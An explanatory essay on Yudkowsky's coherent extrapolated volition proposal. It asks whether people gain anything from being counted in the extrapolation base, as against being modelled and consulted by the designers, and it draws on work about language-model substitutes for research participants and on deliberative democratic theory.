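# Inclusion and simulation in coherent extrapolated volition: what a person's actual participation changes when everyone is modelled anyway

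## How coherent extrapolated volition turns a person into a model

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a very powerful artificial intelligence should aim at, assuming its builders know how to give it a specific goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in his 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He distrusted both moral principles written down by programmers, which would contain their mistakes, and people's present wishes, which rest on false beliefs and haste. So he wanted the AI to work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought longer and were more the people they wish to be, and to act only where those wishes agree.

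The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity, in which the builders specify how to find the goal and the machine finds it. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, treats CEV as an early version of indirect normativity and a precursor of its own programme, which does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that hosts Yudkowsky's later account, lists older relatives in moral philosophy, including the ideal advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, which are based on the judgement of a better-informed version of the person.

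### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky starts with a simple example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. Fred guesses that it is in A and asks for that box, but a helper knows that it is in B. Giving Fred box A would satisfy his request but leave him without the diamond. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's *decision* and box B his *volition*, because Fred would have asked for B had he known where the diamond was.

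A helper that knows Fred's volition still has to decide how to act on it. It could advise Fred to change his request, show him what is in both boxes, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make his mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

Extrapolation looks trivial in the box example, because a Fred who knows about the diamond is almost the same as the actual Fred. Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks him what the code of a friendly AI should look like. To answer, Fred would need years of schooling and answers to moral questions he cannot yet pose. The different people he might become along the way would probably write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them. Still, he already has some relevant wishes. He may not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want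 anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips.

### From evidence to action

Yudkowsky uses the term *dynamic* for the procedure that turns knowledge about a person into a statement of their volition. He gives no formula for it and says its insides are, for now, "something complicated", but the process breaks into five steps.

1. Evidence. $E_i$ is what the AI knows about person $i$: what they have said and done, perhaps a scan of their brain.
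2. Model. $M_i = f(E_i)$ is a representation of the person that the AI can use to predict what they would want. The function $f$ is the modelling method.
3. Idealisation. $V_i = T(M_i)$. The operation $T$ changes the model, for instance by adding knowledge or time to think, and $V_i$ is what the changed model wants. This is the person's extrapolated volition.
4. Aggregation. $A(V_1, \dots, V_N; w_1, \dots, w_N)$ combines the volitions of all $N$ people in the *extrapolation base*, the set of people who count, with weight $w_i$ for person $i$.
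5. Action. The AI acts on $A$, or holds off.

In the box case, the evidence about Fred is his request for box A and his remark that he wants a diamond. The AI therefore models him as wanting a diamond and believing that it is in A. The AI knows, independently of the evidence about Fred, that the diamond is in B. $T$ adds this knowledge to the model, replacing Fred's false belief but leaving his desire unchanged. In the resulting volition, $V$, Fred wants box B. Nobody else in the base minds which box he opens, so nothing in the aggregate counts against his volition, and the AI gives him B.

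People routinely act on a model of what someone else would want if they knew more. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the fullest later statement of the proposal, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from a refrigerator that contains only lemonade. Someone who brings the lemonade has modelled the friend, corrected the model to include what is in the refrigerator, and acted on the result.

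### What the idealising step does

The essay's best-known sentence defines CEV as the wish we would have under four conditions, each of which is an instruction for $T$: if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we would like to be, and "had grown up farther together".

The diamond example illustrates knowing more. Thinking faster applies to someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week's thought would find and prefer a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. To illustrate being more the people we wish we were, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to murder Steve, and explains that Steve hurts other people and somebody has to stop him. Suppose the AI can look inside Fred's mind. It finds that Fred simply hates Steve and that the rest is rationalisation, but also that Fred believes hatred never justifies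 killing and hopes one day to hate nobody. If the AI reduces the hatred in its model of Fred, the resulting Fred is horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

The same idealising step, $T$, can give different answers for the same person depending on the evidence used to build the model. A model based only on Fred's own words would show a man with a public-spirited reason for killing Steve, and it would contain no hatred for $T$ to reduce.

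Because of the phrase "had grown up farther together", the extrapolation has to include people arguing with and influencing one another. Yudkowsky does not want to know what Fred would become alone in a padded cell. Strictly, $T$ takes everyone's models as input at once, and $V_i = T(M_i)$ is shorthand.

Extrapolation also seems circular. Yudkowsky wants each volition "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so Fred has a say in which of his desires should count, but this leaves open which version of Fred decides. Yudkowsky's solution is to iterate. Asking what definition of wisdom Fred would choose if he were wiser makes no sense before "wiser" has been defined. We can instead ask what definition he would choose if he knew more and thought faster, apply that definition, put the question to the resulting Fred, and repeat until the answers settle. The process has to start from the present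 person, with some initial $T$ that the programmers supply.

The later Arbital account describes three core directions for extrapolating a single person: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, with some added self-control. In its notation, an asterisk after a verb, as in want*, marks what someone would want after extrapolation. This prevents the common mistake of reading a claim about idealised wishes as a claim about the wishes people have now.

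### Spread and distance

$V_i$ is seldom a single answer and is better pictured as a range of possible answers, each with a probability. Yudkowsky calls the width of this range *spread*. You might predictably want a banana tomorrow, predictably not want one, or have a 30% chance of wanting one that depends on things nobody can compute. Idealisation can increase spread, as when a person who has not decided what kind of person to be carries that uncertainty into hundreds of later choices. It can also reduce spread, since someone torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. A related quantity, *muddle*, measures self-contradiction, as when a person wants a banana only while they do not have one.

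*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the person as they are now. At short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in retrospect. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. For Fred, box B is a short-distance case and sparing Steve is a medium-distance one. Yudkowsky thinks a person helping a friend should stop where the friend stops agreeing, because people extrapolate one another unreliably and are too eager to run each other's lives. He does not apply that limit to the AI, which may go to greater distances under different precautions.

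Checking also gets difficult here, because nobody can observe the man Fred would be after fifty years of growth, while anyone can open the box to test the claim about the diamond. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI to people's aspirations by another route, uses this difficulty to criticize CEV. It argues that CEV's standard of correctness is still what humanity would want, so applying the standard means solving the whole extrapolation problem, whereas one can check an AI's accuracy or competence against outside facts today.

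### Many people at once

The extrapolation base in the Arbital account is everyone now alive, including very young children, uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, and any cryonics patients whom medicine can revive. It leaves out animals and the dead. The reasoning is that the living people's volitions can bring them in if the living would, on reflection, want that, whereas including them from the start might make an error permanent. Everyone in the base has equal weight. Yudkowsky held in 2004 that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and on Arbital he extends this to the people who fund the project. A commenter on that page disputes how natural equal weighting is. The commenter says a rich person might argue for weight by present influence and a traditionalist for equal weight to all humans who ever lived, and sees no strong reason why everybody should settle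 on one scheme.

Even when everyone has equal weight, the result depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky (2004) defines *coherence* as strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions that are neither muddled nor spread out on the point in question, with no strong disagreement to counter it. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The Arbital version borrows Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which each party has limited influence and may use much of it on the issue it cares about most. A small minority who strongly want* to protect animals could then prevail if the majority does not much care* either way.

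The 2004 rules are also deliberately asymmetric. Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about, and as our extrapolated selves become more distant from us, their requests for action should lose weight faster than their objections. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we could not follow. That is a poor reason to fill present-day lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

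In the last two steps, Fred the hunter-gatherer's volition about the detailed code of an AI adds little to any positive instruction, because it is distant and widely spread. His volition about paperclips is close and firm, and it agrees with nearly everyone else's, so the aggregate contains a clear "no" to the paperclip machine. In Arbital's similar example, people coherently want* a machine not to turn them into paperclips but disagree* about pizza toppings, so the AI should stop the machine and leave the toppings alone. In a remark that LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reproduces, Yudkowsky explained that "coherent" means the AI acts only on the coherent parts of people's extrapolated volitions, not that every extrapolated volition is coherent.

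If spread and muddle are too great at the action step, a young AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down in an orderly way rather than guess. The dynamic may also return the answer "Humanity does not want anything in this sense". Yudkowsky also considers a Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only "proceed" or "stop".

### What was out of date in two days

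Yudkowsky declared the essay obsolete before releasing it. He was withdrawing its conflation of two purposes for CEV, though readers sometimes think he disavowed CEV itself. The first purpose was to serve as an *initial dynamic*, a procedure that runs first and determines what procedure humanity would like next. The second was to be what he called a Nice Place to Live, a lasting arrangement under which people spend their lives.

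The rules about coherence and influence turned out to belong mainly to the lasting arrangement. Yudkowsky reasoned that a requirement of broad compromise, once built into the first step, would be very hard to remove, because removing it would take a compromise. A sufficiently strong result should perhaps be able to rewrite the initial dynamic outright. He therefore demoted those rules to ones the initial dynamic might include if they did no harm there. The sixty-against-ten arithmetic and the cheesecake asymmetry are best read as illustrations of his aim, with no exact formula for $A$ behind them.

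Yudkowsky warned that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005, but he kept it. His Arbital article defends the proposal at length, and he was still adding notes to the article in 2023. It changes the proposal's timing more than its content. He writes that CEV is far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a smarter-than-human AI, and that a project should begin with a system for limited tasks and keep CEV as something its members might agree on for their second. The article keeps the principle of acting only where extrapolated wishes agree, and the sequence from evidence through model to extrapolated volition.

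### The model is there from the start

No step in this sequence involves asking the living Fred. Yudkowsky regrets that people don't have a little display on the back of the neck that shows their volition, so his dynamic has to construe it from knowledge about the person, which could be a full brain scan or "an approximate model of your mind-state". When a reader asked how the extrapolation would work (Question 1 in the essay's closing list), he answered that he had in mind "a detailed model of each individual mind", with enough detail to work out how knowing more or thinking faster would change that mind.

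In the same answer, Yudkowsky writes that the result in principle approximates what would happen if someone reached into your mind and upgraded it, inserted new knowledge, had you sit down and think for a year, and watched what your opinion was after fifty more years of growing up. Nobody could do this to billions of people before deciding what to do, and doing it would change them, so the AI has to predict the outcome. The companion article on Arbital, discussing a single person, says that we cannot run the extrapolation on ourselves, but that an AI could run an approximation of it "over a good model of your actual mind".

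CEV therefore models everyone, including the people its builders can reach. Step 2 applies to the programmer and the donor as well as to the child in an uncontacted tribe. Even a complete brain readout is only evidence about a person as they are, so the AI still has to use it to build a model that can answer "what if?" questions about them.

### One model per person, or one for everybody

Yudkowsky's answers to questions 5 and 10 in the same list suggest that the model of each person could be much less detailed than an individual mind. Question 5 is about what happens if accurate modelling needs so much detail that the model is itself a person. Yudkowsky replies that avoiding this might limit how well the AI can predict individuals but still let it predict humankind as a whole, because a large population can be more predictable than any member of it. For example, he thinks an approximate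 extrapolation that gives 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition might be enough to design the successor procedure.

In symbols, let $X$ be the proposition and $p$ the share of the base who would endorse it after extrapolation:

$$p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[V_i \text{ endorses } X]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if person $i$'s volition endorses $X$ and 0 if it does not. Every person appears in the definition of $p$. But the AI does not have to compute every term in order to estimate the sum. It could build one model of the population, $M_P = f(E_P)$, from whatever evidence it has about people in general, idealise that, and read off a range for $p$.

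Polling shows how little information about individuals such a range can require. A random sample of about 2,650 people is enough to estimate a proportion near 80% to within two percentage points at 99% confidence, whether the population is a country or the whole planet. Extrapolated opinions are harder to measure than poll answers because no one can collect them by asking, and an error in $f$ or $T$ that affects every model in the same direction does not shrink as the sample grows. The calculation covers only the uncertainty from leaving people out, which can be small even when the process leaves out nearly everyone.

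In his answer to Question 10, Yudkowsky says the process aims at "a population volition, not the volition of any one individual". He describes it as an extrapolation of individual minds and their interactions, like the detailed minds of Question 1, because he is defining what he wants to approximate. The actual computation may be much cruder. If humanity needs only a few emergency measures on which almost all plausible volitions agree, then even "extremely gross modeling from a tiny information base" might predict some of them correctly. He adds that the extrapolation may or may not be fine enough for something like a vote among individual volitions to emerge from it.

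A person can be in the extrapolation base, with full weight, even if the AI never builds a distinct model of them. If Fred's extrapolated volition on $X$ were reversed, the true value of $p$ would change by one part in about eight billion, but a population model's estimate of "78% to 82%" would stay the same unless some evidence about Fred had gone into it.

How much this matters depends on the question. Where nearly everyone agrees, as about the paperclips, a rough model of humankind will probably predict Fred's view correctly, even if the AI has no evidence that he exists. A rough model is less reliable in the cases for which Yudkowsky wanted more than a head count. To judge whether a strong preference held by 10% of people should outweigh a weak one held by 60%, the AI needs information about how many people hold each view, how strongly they hold it and how muddled it is. The smaller and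 more unusual the group with the strong objection, the less likely a coarse model is to include it. If the hunter-gatherers of Fred's islands would object, on reflection, to something that the rest of humanity would mildly welcome, the AI will find that out only if it has evidence about them.

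## What the contrast between real inclusion and simulation gets wrong

People who discuss CEV sometimes propose that the team building the AI extrapolate only its own members' volitions. If the members are decent, their idealised selves will want to know how everyone else sees the world, and the AI can tell them by simulating everyone else's perspective. The team would avoid putting eight billion people in the extrapolation base, and the rest of humanity would supposedly lose nothing. Critics answer that simulating people does not include them, and that the team would be taking control of the future while pretending otherwise.

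The critics are right that the outsiders lose something. But they misdescribe the loss, because CEV would model the outsiders even if it included them.

### The rebuttal, premise by premise

The rebuttal to the critics has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Inclusion in CEV means having an extrapolated volition.
2. The AI computes each extrapolated volition from a model of the person.
3. Therefore the AI simulates the people it includes, too.

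Premise 2 is the easiest to defend, since no step of CEV involves asking the living person. A critic could try to avoid the premise by proposing that living people actually study, argue and grow wiser over decades while the AI waits for their answer. That plan makes sense, but it would replace CEV rather than let anyone take part in it without a model.

The premise needs a qualification, because if the AI works from one rough model of the whole population, nothing in the computation has to resemble Fred in particular. So the conclusion is too strong if "simulates" means running a detailed copy of each mind. The AI models everyone it includes, but it may model some of them only as part of the population.

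A larger problem with Premise 1 is that it leaves out power. In ordinary speech, including someone usually means giving them some power, such as a seat at the meeting or the right to refuse. A defender of CEV may define inclusion without power, but then cannot also claim that the people in the base have had a say.

Even on the defender's own terms, the definition includes people it should exclude. Decent designers would want to know what Fred would ask for if he knew more, not just what he asks for, so their AI would apply the idealising step to its model of him and compute his extrapolated volition. Premise 1 would then make Fred a member of the base even in a project whose base is meant to contain only its designers. A person belongs to the base when their volition enters the final aggregate with a weight of its own.

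Once we read "simulates" as "models", the conclusion follows, and it refutes the critics' claim that being simulated distinguishes excluded people from included ones. But it doesn't support the designers' claim that excluded people lose nothing.

### Where one can simply ask

The critics' contrast makes good sense in research with human participants. Several researchers and companies have proposed replacing them with large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) reviewed sixteen of these proposals: thirteen papers and technical reports and three commercial products. They started with eight that had attracted attention in journals or on social media and found the rest by following citations. They kept only sources that tested or pursued the idea rather than just discussing it. They each read the sources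 and marked the reasons given for replacing people, then sorted those reasons into themes together.

Ten of the sixteen sources favoured substitution, five were mixed and one was critical. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale. Eight mentioned lower costs, and one of these put the cost at about a thirtieth that of online crowd workers. Eight aimed to make their data more demographically diverse by having a model answer as a member of some group. Six aimed to protect participants from harm, for instance by trying out on a model what to say to a suicidal person. The authors chose the sample by hand and do not call it exhaustive, so the ten-to-one split is weak evidence of what researchers generally think, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

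Some of their objections are practical. The models of the time made things up, kept the attitudes of their training period, and imitated liberal, educated and well-paid people better than older, religious or widowed ones. Text also cannot replace measurements of reaction time or pupil dilation. Agnew and colleagues accept that better models might overcome all of these problems.

They think three other objections would remain however much the models improved, because replacing participants with language models conflicts with the values of representation, inclusion and understanding. Representation means making people's interests present in a process that responds to them. Inclusion, following Sherry Arnstein's 1969 work on citizen participation, means redistributing power to the people who take part. A human participant can withhold data, drop out, complain, or report an unethical study to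 a regulator or a journalist. A language model does none of these things, and the participant's power passes to the developer.

Understanding concerns how a researcher interprets an answer. When a participant rates a website two out of seven, the researcher takes the click to express a preference because the researcher can imagine being in the participant's place and clicking for that reason. The authors imagine an alien that wanders into the laboratory and nudges the mouse, registering the same rating. The researcher would then have no grounds for recording a preference. Language models are less foreign than the alien because they learn from human writing, but the authors think researchers can imagine themselves in a model's place only to a very limited degree.

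Replacing the website tester with a model loses something because the tester already prefers one design or the other, and an hour with them is enough to find out which. Under CEV, the question is what the tester would want after fifty more years of growing up, and the living tester doesn't know that either. Talking to them would provide evidence about them, possibly excellent evidence, but not the extrapolated volition itself, so the model would not be replacing an answer they already have.

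The objection about power still holds, because it never assumed that there was an answer to collect. A living person can refuse a brain scan, dispute the method or demand that the project stop, whether or not they are in the base. A hunter-gatherer who has never heard of the project could have full weight in the aggregate and no power over it, while an inspector with the authority to close it down might have no more weight than anybody else.

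Later work on substitution has looked for proper uses for models of people. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, rejects replacing people with models and attributes the idea's appeal to six fallacies. These include assuming that a language model represents the average human and that agreement between its answers and people's answers explains why people answer as they do. Lin gives the example of a prompt beginning "Mao Zedong was". A model trained only on text in simplified Chinese would probably continue it more favourably than one trained only on English, but neither would be giving its opinion of Mao. Lin still thinks researchers can use models to simulate roles and responses if they treat the output as a supplement and check it against data from people.

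Agnew and colleagues also leave room for models, provided that participants have power over the research. Participants would help to set a project's agenda and then supervise their substitutes, with some way to object when a substitute misrepresents them. People may even want to give up their part in the research, but the researchers should ask them first. CEV could meet Lin's condition only for short distances, as with Fred's diamond, because there are no human data for checking a prediction about Fred after fifty years of reflection. The supervision condition is easier to apply to CEV, because it concerns what living people may do about their models now.

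### Counted and consulted

The critics of the shortcut were trying to describe a difference in how the AI uses its model of a person. The AI can give that person's volition its own weight in the final aggregate (a *counted volition*), or it can use the model only to inform someone else's extrapolation (a *consulted model*). The difference doesn't depend on how detailed or accurate the model is, since the same model of Fred can be used either way.

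Suppose that in a world of a hundred people, ninety outsiders each prefer outcome Y to outcome X by 1 unit, and ten designers each prefer X to Y by 2 units. Suppose also that the units are comparable between people and that the AI simply adds up preferences, which is much cruder than anything Yudkowsky had in mind. If the AI counts everyone equally, Y wins by 90 to 20.

Now suppose that the AI counts only the designers. They are not selfish, so each of them gives weight $a$ to the outsiders' average preference and $1-a$ to their own. Each designer's overall margin in favour of X is then

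$$2(1-a) - 1 \cdot a = 2 - 3a$$

This is positive, and X wins, whenever $a$ is below 2/3.

| Weight $a$ that designers give the outsiders | Margin for X | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | X |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | X |
| 2/3 | 0 | tie |
| 0.9 | −0.7 | Y |
| 1 | −1 | Y |

Designers who give the outsiders as much weight as themselves ($a = 0.5$) still choose X. At $a = 0.9$, the designers' margin for X equals the average margin per person under an equal count, which is $(20-90)/100 = -0.7$.

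The match occurs because the outsiders make up nine tenths of the population. More generally, let the outsiders be a share $q$ of everyone, let each prefer Y by $u$, and let each designer prefer X by $d$ and give weight $a$ to the outsiders' preferences. The average margin for Y is $qu - (1-q)d$ when everyone counts and $au - (1-a)d$ when only the designers do. The second exceeds the first by $(a-q)(u+d)$, which is zero only when $a = q$. Consultation therefore reproduces the equal count, whatever people want, only if the designers care about the outsiders in exact proportion to their numbers.

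In the equal count, the outsiders' influence comes from the weight $w_i$ that the procedure assigns to each person. In the designers' version, it comes from $a$, which depends on how much the designers care about the outsiders. If extrapolation makes the designers a little less concerned for others and $a$ falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the outcome changes from Y to X even though the outsiders still want the same things. $a$ may also vary from one question to the next, because the designers may care a great deal about the outsiders' health and very little about their religion.

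The accuracy of the AI's model is a separate issue. If the AI estimates the outsiders' preference for Y at 0.2 units instead of the true 1, X wins the equal count by 20 to 18. Designers with $a = 0.9$ also choose X, by 0.02. A bad model does the outsiders the same damage whether the AI counts them or consults them, and a perfect model would not change the difference between counting and consulting.

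Consultation can also treat people better than counting does. If the proportions are reversed, so that ten outsiders prefer Y by 1 unit and ninety insiders prefer X by half a unit, X wins an equal count by 45 to 10. But Y wins if the AI counts only the insiders and they give the outsiders a weight of one half. A small group surrounded by generous people might therefore do better without a vote, as long as those people remain generous.

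The example uses the designers' preferences before any concern for others, but an actual extrapolated volition would include whatever concern the person has. Someone the AI counts would therefore normally influence the result both directly and through everyone who cares about them. Animals and the dead would have only the indirect influence in Arbital's version of CEV, since they are outside the base. A person who wants* animals protected may have to use some of their own bargaining strength to get it, which Arbital regards as fair. Similarly, any weight the designers in the example give the outsiders reduces the weight on their own preference.

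Lafont (2020), in *Democracy without Shortcuts*, refers to a related distinction in democratic theory. The philosopher Niko Kolodny distinguishes correspondence, where a decision matches what a person wants, from contributory influence, where the person's own judgement helps to produce the decision. Designers with $a = 0.9$ give the outsiders correspondence. The equal count makes the outsiders' volitions part of what produces the decision. But Kolodny was writing about democracy, and nobody votes in CEV, so even a counted volition influences the decision through a model.

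### The case for a narrow base

Consultation appeals to someone inside a narrow base because the AI takes account of other people exactly as much as the insider would want on reflection. A wider base can only add influence that the insider would not have chosen to give.

Some supporters of CEV doubt that it matters much whose minds are extrapolated. They think extrapolating a single ordinary brain would probably lead to the same final answers as extrapolating everybody's, because the extrapolated person would want to take everyone else's mind into account and could tell the AI to do so. They also argue that the universe holds so many resources that one person's selfish wishes would soon be satisfied, leaving nearly everything for the good of others.

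In this argument, only one person's volition counts at first and outsiders are merely consulted, but that volition's answer is to count everyone. The outsiders would then have weights under a rule, though only because of the person who happened to go first. Abundant resources help where people want good lives for themselves. They help less where people disagree about what should happen to others, because no amount of resources can satisfy both a person who wants slavery abolished everywhere and a person who wants to keep it somewhere.

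Whether one brain would be enough also depends on what the AI extracts from it. If the AI extrapolates the cognitive machinery that all humans share, individual differences drop out and any healthy brain might be enough. If it starts from one person's values, many people expect the result to differ between an ancient Roman, a modern liberal and a present-day autocrat. Nobody has run an extrapolation, so each side is relying on intuition about how far values converge.

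The claim of convergence is also hard to reconcile with the usual motive for a narrow base. Those who want to extrapolate only a trusted team often say that the team would be safer than humanity at large and that the result would respect everyone anyway. But if the team's volition would give the same answer as everyone's, choosing the team for its values makes the result no safer. If the answers would differ, the team cannot reassure outsiders that the choice of base makes no difference.

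An argument from 2011 offers a way out of this dilemma on practical grounds. Under this proposal, the AI would extrapolate the volitions of a small, distinguished group, such as the winners of the scientific Nobel Prizes, even though all of humanity is the natural choice. Scanning every brain on Earth before switching the AI on might be impossible, and some people would refuse. A fairly uniform group would have less internal conflict, so its extrapolated volitions would be more likely to agree. A flawed extrapolation of everyone might also obscure what most people value, in which case a good extrapolation of a few could serve humanity better. On this view, disenfranchising everyone else matters very little compared with the joy and suffering at stake.

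The practical part of the argument assumes that a person has to supply a brain scan to count. Yudkowsky's remarks about population models suggest otherwise, since the AI could scan a random sample and still define its target as everyone's volition. People replying at the time made much the same point when they suggested choosing the subset by lottery. If calculating from a subset were efficient, a competent AI could also work that out for itself, without its programmers excluding everyone else from the definition.

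The remaining claim is that some people make better starting points. Nobel laureates are a poor test of it, because the committees do not select for kindness and the laureates come disproportionately from Western universities. The more serious worry is the general one, that most of humanity, however wise, might turn out to want something terrible. In 2004 Yudkowsky answered by asking what we would want al-Qaeda's programmers to do if they were building the AI. Surely we would want them to extrapolate all of humanity. A defender of the narrow base agrees but sees no inconsistency, because they are confident that al-Qaeda is worse than humanity as a whole and that their own chosen group is better. The argument then depends on whether a team may act on its confidence in its own judgement, knowing that every rival team would be just as confident.

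### Fairness and the fight for control

Arbital's case for counting everyone begins with this rivalry. In the article's words, a team that extrapolates only its friends' volition is "being jerks to everyone else". People who would not accept one another's values might still accept a procedure that treats them alike.

The article compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program a preferred figure into an AI, and both would dislike a figure halfway between, but they might agree to have the AI apply the rules of probability to the evidence. Similarly, suppose Alice wants an AI to follow her extrapolated volition rather than Bob's. To win over Carol, Dennis and Evelyn, she must convince them that her volition is closer to theirs than Bob's is. If they care about closeness to their own volitions, they may as well ask for the AI to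 extrapolate all of them. Game theorists call an option like this a Schelling point, a solution people can converge on because it stands out to each of them. This option stands out most while nobody knows the answer, because no one yet has a result to defend.

Counting everyone also weakens the motive to seize the project. In the worked example, designers who promise to consult the outsiders are asking them to trust that $a$ is above 2/3 and will stay there. An outsider who doubts this has a reason to try to become a designer or to stop the designers. That reason is much weaker if the rules give each outsider a weight, though outsiders must still trust the designers to follow the rules.

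The article limits the base to living humans. It leaves out other mammals because including them might make an error permanent and because their extrapolated volitions might be horrifying. But it acknowledges that a project's contributors could leave out the rest of humanity for the same reasons, since counting everyone could be a mistake and everyone's volitions might contain some horror.

A third reason is needed to distinguish the two cases. Living human outsiders are letting the project go ahead and could become angry, withdraw their support or oppose it, while animals and the dead cannot. "The people who are still alive" is therefore a simple boundary around everyone in the present political process.

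The fear of conflict explains why a project would count a general or a rival programmer, but it explains less well why it would count people who are alive and powerless. An uncontacted tribe cannot threaten a project, and a baby cannot withdraw political support. Arbital gives separate reasons for counting them: ignoring the wishes of powerless living people seems worse than ignoring those of the dead, they will be present in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and counting them keeps the boundary simple. Most of these are reasons of decency, and fairness is the main reason for counting Fred the hunter-gatherer.

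The commenter on the same article who doubts that equal weights are the natural choice also challenges the appeal to peace. If the aim is to keep people from fighting, each person should get enough influence to have no incentive to defect. Equal weights would drastically cut the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, who are the people best placed to defect. This is a good objection to the argument from cooperation taken alone. It doesn't affect the argument from fairness, which doesn't depend on giving powerful people what they could get by force.

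Counting everybody creates a further problem, which Thomas Cederborg identified and Yudkowsky conceded in a 2023 note. Suppose the extrapolated volitions bargain with one another, and a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose also that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99%, failing to agree is worth $0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$, slightly worse than nothing. The 1% could then demand almost everything in return for agreeing. Yudkowsky accepted that this is reason enough to reject a random dictator as the starting point for bargaining.

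Changing the bargaining rule removes that particular threat, but a rule that counts people gives them weight regardless of what they want, so hostile people get it too. Designers who consult a sadist without giving them a weight can ignore the sadist's wishes. Arbital starts with everyone in the base and sketches a safeguard in which the AI separately extrapolates the contributors' volitions and uses that extrapolation to approve or reject the result.

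### Civilisations simulated for their arguments

Sometimes the aim is to consult people without counting their wishes. Wei Dai, who writes about the philosophical problems that advanced AI raises, considers someone who controls enormous computing power but trusts neither their own philosophical judgement nor their AI's. He suggests simulating a diverse range of civilisations and studying their philosophical conclusions. Diversity matters because a single civilisation or AI might fall into a trap that others avoid.

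Before reading any of the arguments, he would have simple, secure programs gather statistics on what proportion of the civilisations believe they have solved ethics or decision theory, how many clusters of answers there are, and whether certain kinds of civilisation favour certain answers. He would then decide which arguments might be safe and worth reading, since a sufficiently persuasive bad argument could corrupt the reader.

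One objection is that anyone who trusts an AI to pick out good reasoning from thousands of civilisations could trust it to do the reasoning itself. Dai replies that asking an AI to do philosophy would not provide the same information. Ten thousand years of thought by one mind can't show how often other minds with different starting points reach the same conclusions. Dai also doubts that he, or even a whole society, would be a good starting point for extrapolation, so his proposal gives little support to a team that wants to extrapolate only its own members.

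The proposal only needs models to consult. A simulated civilisation might produce an argument that changes everybody's mind about ethics and still have no weight in any aggregate, just as a dead philosopher can change how people vote without being on the electoral roll. The models don't represent anyone outside the simulation who could complain about being left out. If the simulations were detailed enough to contain people, those people might have claims of their own, but only about how the simulator treats them. The outsiders in the 90-to-10 example differ from the simulated philosophers because they exist and will have to live with X or Y, so an AI could learn everything it needs from models of them and still owe them a vote.

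### Imagining other people

Political theorists have debated a version of this question about ordinary citizens. Deliberative democrats hold that good collective decisions come from discussion among the people affected, but a country of millions cannot hold one discussion. In *Democratic Deliberation Within*, Robert Goodin proposes that much of the deliberation take place in each citizen's head, where people who cannot be "conversationally present" can be "imaginatively present". Goodin (2003) develops the idea in *Reflective Democracy*, in which citizens imagine themselves in other people's position and ask what those people would say about a proposal.

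Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, give some evidence that private reflection does more than deliberative democrats tend to assume. They analysed an Australian citizens' jury, a group of ordinary people who study a public question together, on an environmental issue. The jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase, which involved much private thinking, than during the formal discussion that followed. This is one jury on one issue, and the information phase came first, so it had the first chance to change attitudes. A change in a juror's attitude also doesn't show whether the juror had correctly imagined anyone else's. Some advocates of randomly selected citizen bodies are nonetheless enthusiastic about the idea. *Imaginative Randomocracy*, a draft paper introduced in *Sortition and the need for Internal Deliberation*, offers tentative experiments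 in support of the slogan that "talking is bad and imagining is good".

Goodin's citizens consult models of one another, as the designers do in the worked example, but he proposes this for a democracy in which the citizens also vote, so each has a weight of their own. Ralston, who recommends Goodin's account to admirers of the philosopher John Dewey, notes that deliberating in one's own mind does not rule out deliberating in a group. A team that extrapolates only itself would be using the modelling in Goodin's proposal without the votes.

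Iris Marion Young's *Asymmetrical Reciprocity* (1997) examines moral respect between people whose situations differ. As La Caze (2020) summarises the argument in *Seeing Oneself through the Eyes of the Other*, we cannot understand other people's experiences by imagining ourselves in their place, because life histories and social positions vary too much. Respect should therefore be reciprocal without assuming symmetry. A designer who imagines being Fred the hunter-gatherer is likely to imagine himself on an island, still wanting what a designer wants.

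Other philosophers have thought Young's account incomplete. La Caze uses friendship and political representation to argue that self-respect complicates it. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity and Practical Agency*, an essay on Young and Seyla Benhabib, argues that recognising another person as a full moral agent requires both symmetry and asymmetry. That seems right for modelling, too. If the AI assumed no likeness, it could not infer from Fred's request for a box that he wants what is in it.

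Goodin's hope and Young's objection both concern human imagination, which has little to work with except the imaginer's own mind. An AI could make the projection Young warned about by taking its model of a designer, $f(E_{\text{designer}})$, changing the surroundings to a forest and calling the result Fred. But it could also build $f(E_{\text{Fred}})$ from evidence about Fred himself, which requires something that came from Fred. Giving Fred a weight of his own does not guarantee that the AI will use the second method, because it could give that weight to a projected Fred as easily as it could consult one.

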